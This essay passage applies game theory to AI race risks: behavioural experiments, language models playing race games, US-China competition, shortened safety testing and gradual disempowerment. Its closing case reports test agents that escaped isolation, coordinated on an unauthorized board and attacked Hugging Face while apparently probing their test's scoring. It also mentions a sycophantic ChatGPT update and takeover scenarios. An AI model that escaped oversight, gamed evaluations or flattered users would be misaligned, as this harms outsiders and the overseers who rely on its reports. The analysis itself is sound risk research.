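Players did seem to respond to their opponents' choices. In one of the statistical models, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This is the best-supported finding, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and they warn against reading it as proof of cause and effect.

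The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one model and not significant in another. In both models, the relationship was reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves.

A shared catastrophe would have changed the incentives. At the maximum risk of 90%, someone who always plays Safe against a rival who always plays Unsafe gets 5.4 points for certain. If the rival's setback wiped out both players, the same strategy would get only 0.54 points on average, because losing the race would no longer keep the careful player out of danger. People facing a private risk have a reason to be careful whatever their rival does, and sharing the risk can remove that reason.

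### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play this race and compared them with the human players in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73% to 83% for three Gemini models.

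Players with similar averages can behave very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' opening moves into eleven patterns and found some people following each one, but Claude Opus 5 followed only two. People reacted mainly to what their opponent had just done, but GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on who was ahead.

Some models may not have understood the race. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, its choices depended on which letter stood for "safe". Larger models may do better, but a sensible-looking move does not show that a model has understood the payoffs. These results can help predict how AI agents would behave in such a game, but they are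 poor evidence of how the people who run AI companies would behave.

### Role-playing an AI race

Role-play gives people many more options than just Safe and Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2025 paper on role-play by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. It analyzes 43 sessions, held between 2020 and 2024, of Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the future of AI.

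Sessions like these can reveal moves that a payoff table leaves out, such as an attack on a rival or a deal with a third party. They are much less useful for estimating how often something would happen. Players lose nothing if the simulated world ends, and they may act the way a president or chief executive is supposed to act. The results also depend on the designers' beliefs about AI, because their rules determine what follows from each move, so a race that ends in disaster under those rules is not independent evidence that a real one would.

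### Scenarios written to fit a game

The same problem appears in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a recent test of language models. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 1,612 entries from a public list of AI risks. They had GPT-5.1 decide which entries involved strategic choices by several parties and which standard games could describe them. GPT-5.1 then wrote a story for each pairing of risk and game, with the order of the payoffs fixed in advance. After filtering, 1,535 stories remained.

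Fifteen models read the stories and chose what to do, each playing against itself. On average, they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time:

| Game in the story | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% |
| Stag hunt | 57% |
| Chicken | 77% |
| No conflict of interest | 100% |

In the prisoner's dilemma stories, Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best joint outcome 98% of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast reached it 2% of the time. Presentation also affected the models' choices. When they saw only the payoffs, without a story, they chose the equilibrium move about 91% of the time.

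These experiments don't show that the risks really are prisoner's dilemmas or stag hunts. In one story, a defense minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons is told that accelerating alone is the best outcome, mutual limits are better than an arms race, and limiting alone is the worst outcome. This is the prisoner's dilemma ordering, T > R > P > S. A model's answer is evidence of how it plays a prisoner's dilemma, but not of whether real governments rank the outcomes this way.

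The process of writing the stories is more informative about how to classify threats. GPT-5.1 found strategic choices by several parties in only 604 of the 1,612 risks, or 37%, and each of these fitted three different games on average. A language model's sorting is weak evidence, but it illustrates that it is often unclear from a description of an AI risk which game the parties are in, or whether they are in one at all.

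Cobben and colleagues also found that a remedy for one game can do harm in another. A trusted mediator that recommended moves to both sides raised the overall rate of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. But in chicken, letting players exchange messages raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 26%, and contracts raised it to 38%. Models often went ahead when a message or contract indicated that the other side would give way.

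### From students to states and companies

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each student €20 that could not go toward chips, so that nobody would lose their own money. A student whose group bought nothing and suffered the "catastrophe" still went home with €16. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but they would also make restraint more expensive, since a company that slows down could give up billions of dollars.

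The students also played five practice rounds before the real one, but humanity could not learn from its own extinction and try again. Longer experiments have the same problem. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* describes two that ran for 28 days with one round a day. A group that missed its target risked only that day's earnings and could try again the next day.

Most of the players were students or paid volunteers who decided for themselves. A chief executive answers to investors, and a government to voters, generals or a ruling party. The students also faced identical choices, whereas some AI developers are ahead of others and have more to lose by stopping. We therefore cannot assume that states would respect a known danger level as often as the student groups did (18 of 20).

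Comparisons within an experiment are more likely than its success rates to hold outside it. Students who faced a range of 145 to 155 had the same stakes and lack of experience as those who faced 140 to 160, so neither can explain why the first groups did so much better. The groups differed in how much each person's own contribution reduced the risk. States and companies could respond to the same incentive, though probably not at the same point.

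The AI-race experiment supports the more modest conclusion that people often match a rival's unsafe conduct even when doing so could lose them their winnings. In a test of shared catastrophe, a setback would have to wipe out both players' earnings, and neither player should know where the danger begins.

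## Five AI cases: both, one or neither

The five cases below start with a project that has no rivals and end with an incident that has already happened. Each goes through the whole procedure, and in most of them changing one premise would change the verdict.

### A joint project that loses control of a superintelligence

Suppose the United States, China and every company capable of building a superintelligence agree to build one together, and nobody else is trying. The joint laboratory makes a mistake about the system's goals. The system becomes more powerful than all the world's armies, and humans never regain control. This is an existential catastrophe, and competition cannot be the cause because there is none. The members also decide together, so there is no game between them.

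The usual arguments about loss of control do not depend on competition between developers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several. In one, Aguirre argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In another, Cotra argues that the most straightforward way to develop advanced AI will probably lead to loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures. A laboratory in a hurry is more likely to develop AI that way, but so is an unhurried one that doesn't know which countermeasures it needs.

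Physicists faced a comparable question during the Second World War. Some working on the American atomic bomb worried that the explosion's heat might make nitrogen in the air fuse, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. In a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy the reaction would produce with the energy it would lose as radiation. They found that the losses were always larger, so the reaction would die out. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental evidence behind it.

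Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought ignition was impossible and rejected the idea of giving it a probability.

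The bomb project did have a rival, because the Allies feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Compton thought even this could not justify the risk. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote him as saying it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Whether a bomb could ignite the air did not depend on who else was building one, so Germany's surrender in May 1945 did not change that risk. The Americans still went ahead with their test in July, while at war with Japan.

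The parallel is weakest on the numbers, because the physicists could calculate energy gains and losses, while nobody has an equation for whether a superintelligence will escape control. Carlsmith's estimates are judgments, and even his lowest total, about 1%, is more than 3,000 times Compton's limit. A joint project that adopted Compton's limit would need much better evidence of safety than anyone has now.

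The strongest objection is to the technical premise that an AI system with the wrong goals would try to take over. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), also by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, considers the view that most goals do not require extreme amounts of power. It replies that extreme power would still help with many open-ended goals, though settling the matter would take extensive empirical evidence. If the objection is right, this case involves neither an existential risk nor a coordination failure.

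A treaty would achieve nothing here, because every possible rival has already joined the project. The project needs better ways to give AI systems safe goals, outside inspectors with the power to stop it if they find a problem, and rules about who may give the system orders. *Misalignment or misuse?* describes a tradeoff in which making AI more obedient to its owners lowers the risk of takeover but makes the system more useful to an owner with bad intentions.

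### A race between the United States and China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Superintelligence might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two could matter as much as the coalition's did.

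Aschenbrenner sees two routes to a permanent disaster. A dictator with superintelligence could use obedient robots and perfect surveillance to stay in power forever, or a close race could leave no time to make the technology safe. He therefore wants the United States to have a large lead. A two-year lead would let it stop for six months to work on safety, which would be impossible with a lead of two months. Once it was clearly winning, it would offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for China accepting limits on the technology.

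He thinks an earlier treaty would be unstable because a country could gain too much by cheating. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to reduce their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a few secret extra ones would have changed little. If both had agreed to keep none, a country that secretly built a few would have gained an enormous advantage. A secret superintelligence project would give a similar advantage. In the terms used here, Aschenbrenner believes T > R, and his warnings about a close race suggest that he also accepts R > P. This makes the race a prisoner's dilemma.

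### Three dangers of winning

Katzke and Futerman turn the assumptions behind this argument against it. To run the single-developer test on the three dangers they see in a race, suppose the United States has the only superintelligence project:

| Danger | Would it remain? | Would it be existential? |
|---|---|---|
| War between great powers | Yes. China could attack the American project without having one of its own. | Only if humanity could never recover |
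| Loss of control | Yes, but the United States would have more time for safety. | Yes, if it was permanent |
| Concentration of power | Yes. The few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of the country. | Yes, if nobody could ever remove them |

The danger of war is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. Katzke and Futerman point out that a nuclear power about to lose its ability to retaliate would have a strong reason to attack first, perhaps with a limited strike on data centers. The United States could avoid an attack if China did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, which would be difficult given the electricity and chips involved. China might also hold back if it thought it could still win, but that would require the close race Aschenbrenner wants to avoid. He recognizes the incentive to strike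 first and hopes his offer of a deal would remove it.

Losing control of a system would also be worse if it gave its owner a decisive advantage, because a system able to defeat every other army could defeat its owner's army too. Katzke and Futerman add that such an advantage would probably require very fast progress, because rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. That speed would leave little time to develop methods of control.

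They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their payoff table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0. Read in the usual order, the table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, which would make this a harmony game. Their description fits only if the state that races gets the 2, so that T = 2, R = 10, P = 1 and S = 0. Each state should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do so.

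Another of their examples shows how a state that fears losing control of superintelligence could still race to build it. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it will build. But it would choose not to build if an agreement reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to less than 10%, as long as building it first has no other benefits.

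### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion in stages. They begin with the payoffs that people who favor racing seem to have in mind, then revise them:

| Revision | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Mutual racing is more dangerous than its supporters think. | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
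| The winner might not dominate the loser. | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Between the two, since T = R |
| Cooperation brings further benefits. | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

They support the third row by questioning how large a lead a country would need to dominate another. If AI progress is fairly continuous, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. A trailing country could also steal its rival's model or sabotage the rival's data centers before the gap became too large.

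The payoffs in the third row are not enough to stop a race. Under them, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so any doubt that the rival will hold back favors racing. The argument depends on the last row, where the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 because the states also work together on safety and reduce the chance of war. Someone who expects the states to hold back without cooperating would have reason to leave the value at 3.

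But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would have a stronger case if they also reduced the payoff for racing alone, since a lone racer could lose control too. They reduce only the payoff for mutual racing because of this danger. If it also lowered T, the payoff for racing alone, below 3, the game would be a stag hunt without any extra benefits from cooperation.

### Whether each side could check the other

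Inspections could give each state the assurance that a stag hunt requires, but they may also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Coe, Vaynman and Volpe, who find that arms control is hardest when a technology's civilian and military versions look alike and the technology is already used throughout a country. Both are true of AI in general, so Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty covering all AI to fail.

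They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence alone. A project to build it would probably need the largest data centers in the world, which other countries could see, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet. They admit that such a project could become harder to see if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

Their argument for verification also conflicts with part of their argument about danger. They say a decisive advantage would probably come from extremely rapid progress. If so, a cheater might need only a short time to win, and inspectors would have to find the project almost immediately. Verification is easier if progress is slow, but then a decisive advantage is less likely. An assessor should assume the same speed of progress in both arguments.

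Opinions also differ about enforcement. Katzke and Futerman think shared fear of a race might be enough to make states comply, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think penalties might have to be very strong and apply even to small violations. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of Katzke and Futerman's argument, suggests the two governments first discuss the dangers and later create an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

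*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes another option, deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that sabotage would not stop researchers from finding more efficient methods, and that states could end up threatening missile strikes if projects became resistant to cyberattacks. Deterrence might therefore gain time for a treaty but also make war more likely.

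This case probably involves both existential risk and coordination failure. It would not be a coordination failure if either government preferred an open race to mutual restraint. Whether the governments need penalties or mainly assurance depends on what one would gain by racing alone. They would need safety research either way, because all three of Katzke and Futerman's dangers remain even with a single developer. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, notes that his own plan depends on AI staying controllable, and that research on deceptive AI systems has weakened the case for his optimism.

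### Safety tests that get shorter

In April 2025, Criddle reported in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its new model o3 before release. Testers of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, had six months. One of them said testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. People familiar with the tests blamed competition, while OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

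The number of days spent testing is an imperfect measure of safety, since a good automated test may find more problems in an afternoon than a person finds in a month. But automation doesn't fully explain the shorter testing if competition also made OpenAI hurry. To tell how much each contributed, we would want to know which tests OpenAI left out and whether it would have run them without a close rival.

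For the single-developer test, suppose thorough tests cost a developer 1 in delayed income and save it 3 in lawsuits and lost trust. A sole developer would run them. Now suppose there are two developers, and if only one skips the tests, it takes customers worth 4 from the other by releasing first. The payoffs are:

- T = 4 − 3 = 1
- R = −1
- P = −3
- S = −1 − 4 = −5

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers skip the tests and lose 3, when they could have lost only 1 by both testing. If an early release won customers worth only 1, T and S would both be −2. The game would then be harmony, and both would test even without a rule. In this example, competition shortens the tests only if the customers at stake are worth more than 2, the net benefit of testing.

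*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI published in the same month, includes a related condition. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but says it would do so publicly and only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A willingness to relax standards when a rival does suggests P > S, as in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, but does not show whether OpenAI would relax them first.

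Weak testing usually causes harm that people can repair. Later that April, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users too much, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but that the other results looked good. This shows the harm that a gap in testing can cause, but not that competition caused the gap.

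The strongest objection to calling this case non-existential is that a skipped test could have revealed a model capable of escaping human control. The verdict therefore depends on what the model can do. Companies may have the same incentives to skip a test for flattery as to skip one for the ability to take over a data center, but only skipping the second could lead to an existential catastrophe. An assessor should reassess the case when models gain new capabilities, even if the companies' incentives have not changed.

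A different objection is that the developers may be happy with short tests because their customers suffer most of the harm. The developers would then be in deadlock, and regulators would have to impose a common standard, which companies in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome. In either game, the standard should specify what the tests must cover. A minimum number of days would penalize companies that automate their tests well, and companies could meet it without looking for anything important.

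### Gradual disempowerment

AI could also take power from people without disobeying anyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does the work, people lose this influence even if they can still vote.

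Oil-rich states are a partial precedent. A government funded by oil depends less on taxes and can give its citizens less attention. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded by taxes on AI companies to have a similar incentive. It would also have AI systems to watch for protests, making it harder for citizens to object.

Competition drives the process. A company that has people check every decision is slower than one that lets AI decide, and may lose customers. A country that keeps people in charge of its defenses may fear a rival that does not. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that military leaders may consider it irresponsible not to adopt a faster system. Going back becomes harder as more organizations switch. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how people could lose the skills needed to take over again, until turning off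 the systems would cost them their livelihoods.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two levels of harm. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but no longer decide what the economy produces or what their governments do. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet their basic needs. Either could be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, because humanity would have lost the ability to choose its future.

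Solving one part of the problem may make another worse. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The AI companies could also use their profits to lobby for lower taxes.

### The test and the game for gradual disempowerment

In this case, the single-developer test must also remove competition between users. One AI company could sell the same obedient system to thousands of competing businesses and dozens of rival states, and they would still be under pressure to hand over decisions to it. Some of the danger would remain even without that competition, because a government with no rivals might still prefer AI administrators, which are cheap and don't take bribes or challenge its authority.

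Suppose ten companies each decide whether to let AI run them. A company that switches gains 3, but every company loses 1 for each switch, because its owners and workers lose some influence over society. A company that switches alone has a net gain of 2. If the other nine have already switched, the last company still does better by switching, because it loses 7 instead of 9. In this ten-player prisoner's dilemma, all ten switch and lose 7 each, though they would have lost nothing if none had switched.

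If each switch reduced every company's payoff by only 0.2, all ten would gain 1 overall. They would prefer the world in which AI runs everything, so there would be no coordination failure among them. The verdict therefore depends on how much people lose by handing over decisions, and on whether those who choose to do so suffer the loss themselves.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents. In the ten-company example, nobody has to want the result, and no single company could prevent it. The coordination failure itself causes the harm, and the AI systems may never do anything their users did not ask for. In the race between the United States and China, by contrast, a failure to coordinate makes a dangerous technology more likely to escape control.

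### Would people object, and should they?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides toward disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that the feedback in their account only makes things worse, but that people have often resisted new technologies or changed how they used them. He expects conflict over AI to change its course, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

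This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, but a less convincing reason to expect people to win. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that losing each source of influence weakens the others. A strike, for example, doesn't hurt an employer that has already replaced its workers. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, while companies and governments still need people.

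*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises what may be the strongest objection, that handing decisions to AI could be a good thing. Humans can be selfish and incompetent, and AI systems that shared our goals might handle difficult problems better than we do. If people would be better off letting AI decide, mutual restraint is no longer the better outcome in the game. The post also suggests that people could respond to problems as they emerge, and offers a guess that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals.

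*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related suggestion that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. A patient cannot supervise a surgeon during an operation, but can choose the surgeon and refuse the operation. This comparison helps only while people can still refuse. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would lose this ability, because refusing would become too expensive or nobody would need their consent.

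Another hope is that AI systems would keep trading with people because both sides gain. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a model in which the gains from trading with humans fall to zero once AI no longer depends on them. People would still be safe if the AI wanted nothing they had, or if laws still bound it after people had lost their bargaining power. But the model is about AI that does not care about humans, so it fits a later stage of the story better than the beginning, when the systems still obey their users.

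### Remedies that bind the users

Better control of individual AI systems would not be enough, because the systems in this case already follow instructions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of property, and taxing income from AI to support human participation. They also propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. These measurements would help competitors check that others were keeping an agreement, as inspections do under an arms treaty.

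These rules would have to apply to all competitors. If one country gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence, power might shift to countries where citizens had less influence. The rules would also be expensive, and companies would try harder to break them the more they could earn by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be temporary while researchers look for something better. They say nobody has a concrete plan that is likely to solve the problem.

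A narrower agreement may be possible for weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that each country should want its adversaries to keep humans in charge of their forces. A country doesn't need to trust those humans to want this, only to fear them less than fully autonomous weapons. If both sides have this preference, their situation may be closer to a stag hunt than that of companies that profit from every decision they automate.

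### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI described the incident in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

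METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

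This was a serious security failure but not an existential catastrophe. It hurt an organization that could recover, and OpenAI was able to act against the agents once it had identified them. It also easily passes the single-developer test, because a company with no competitors could have given its agents the same task with the same weak isolation, and they could have attacked the same target.

Explaining the attack does not require a coordination failure either. Hugging Face did not choose between restraint and racing, and OpenAI did not want its agents to break in. The agents coordinated with one another too well, but that is not a coordination failure in the sense used here.

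The incident shows that a large group of agents can get around their isolation and harm outsiders while pursuing something their developer did not ask for. This supports one of the technical premises in arguments about loss of control. The incident does not show that the agents had lasting goals of their own, or that they could have kept power against determined human opposition.

How far the incident should change someone's mind depends on how surprising it would have been if AI were easy to control. If someone gave a 5% chance to an existential catastrophe from loss of control, and thought an incident like this was twice as likely in a world heading for such a catastrophe as in one that was not, their estimate should rise to about 9.5%. If they thought it was equally likely in both, perhaps because careless testing would cause such incidents either way, their estimate should not change.

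The attack is even weaker evidence about competitive pressure. METR studied the agents' behavior, which cannot show whether OpenAI would have isolated them better if it had felt less hurried. Internal records might show this, for example if managers had refused staff requests for stronger isolation because a rival was about to release a model. OpenAI's pauses in training after the attack show that it could slow down then, but not that competition had caused the attack.

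Although the incident is neither an existential risk nor a coordination failure, it could be a warning of a larger one. A much more capable group of agents that escaped in the same way might be impossible to stop, as in the case of the joint project that loses control. A single company can act on this warning without a treaty between rivals. It can isolate its agents better and monitor their messages, and it should detect an escape itself rather than learn of it from a victim. If companies neglect these precautions because they fear falling behind, a common standard would also help.

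### The five verdicts

The last column of the table gives the premise most likely to change each verdict.

| Case | Existential risk? | Coordination failure? | Remedy that fits | Disputed premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project loses control of a superintelligence | Yes | No | Safety research, and outsiders who can stop the project | An AI system with the wrong goals would seek extreme power. |
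| United States and China race to superintelligence | Yes, through permanent loss of control or dictatorship | Probably | Verification, penalties if racing alone pays, and safety research | Both governments prefer mutual restraint to an open race. |
| Developers shorten safety tests | Usually not | Yes, if the developers would all prefer longer tests | A common testing standard with penalties | The model could not cause a disaster that people cannot reverse. |
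| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, if permanent | Yes, and it is how the harm comes about | Limits on handing decisions to AI that bind all competing users | People would be worse off if obedient AI systems made the decisions. |
| Attack on Hugging Face | No | No | Better isolation and monitoring of agents under test | None about the event, but its meaning for larger risks is disputed. |
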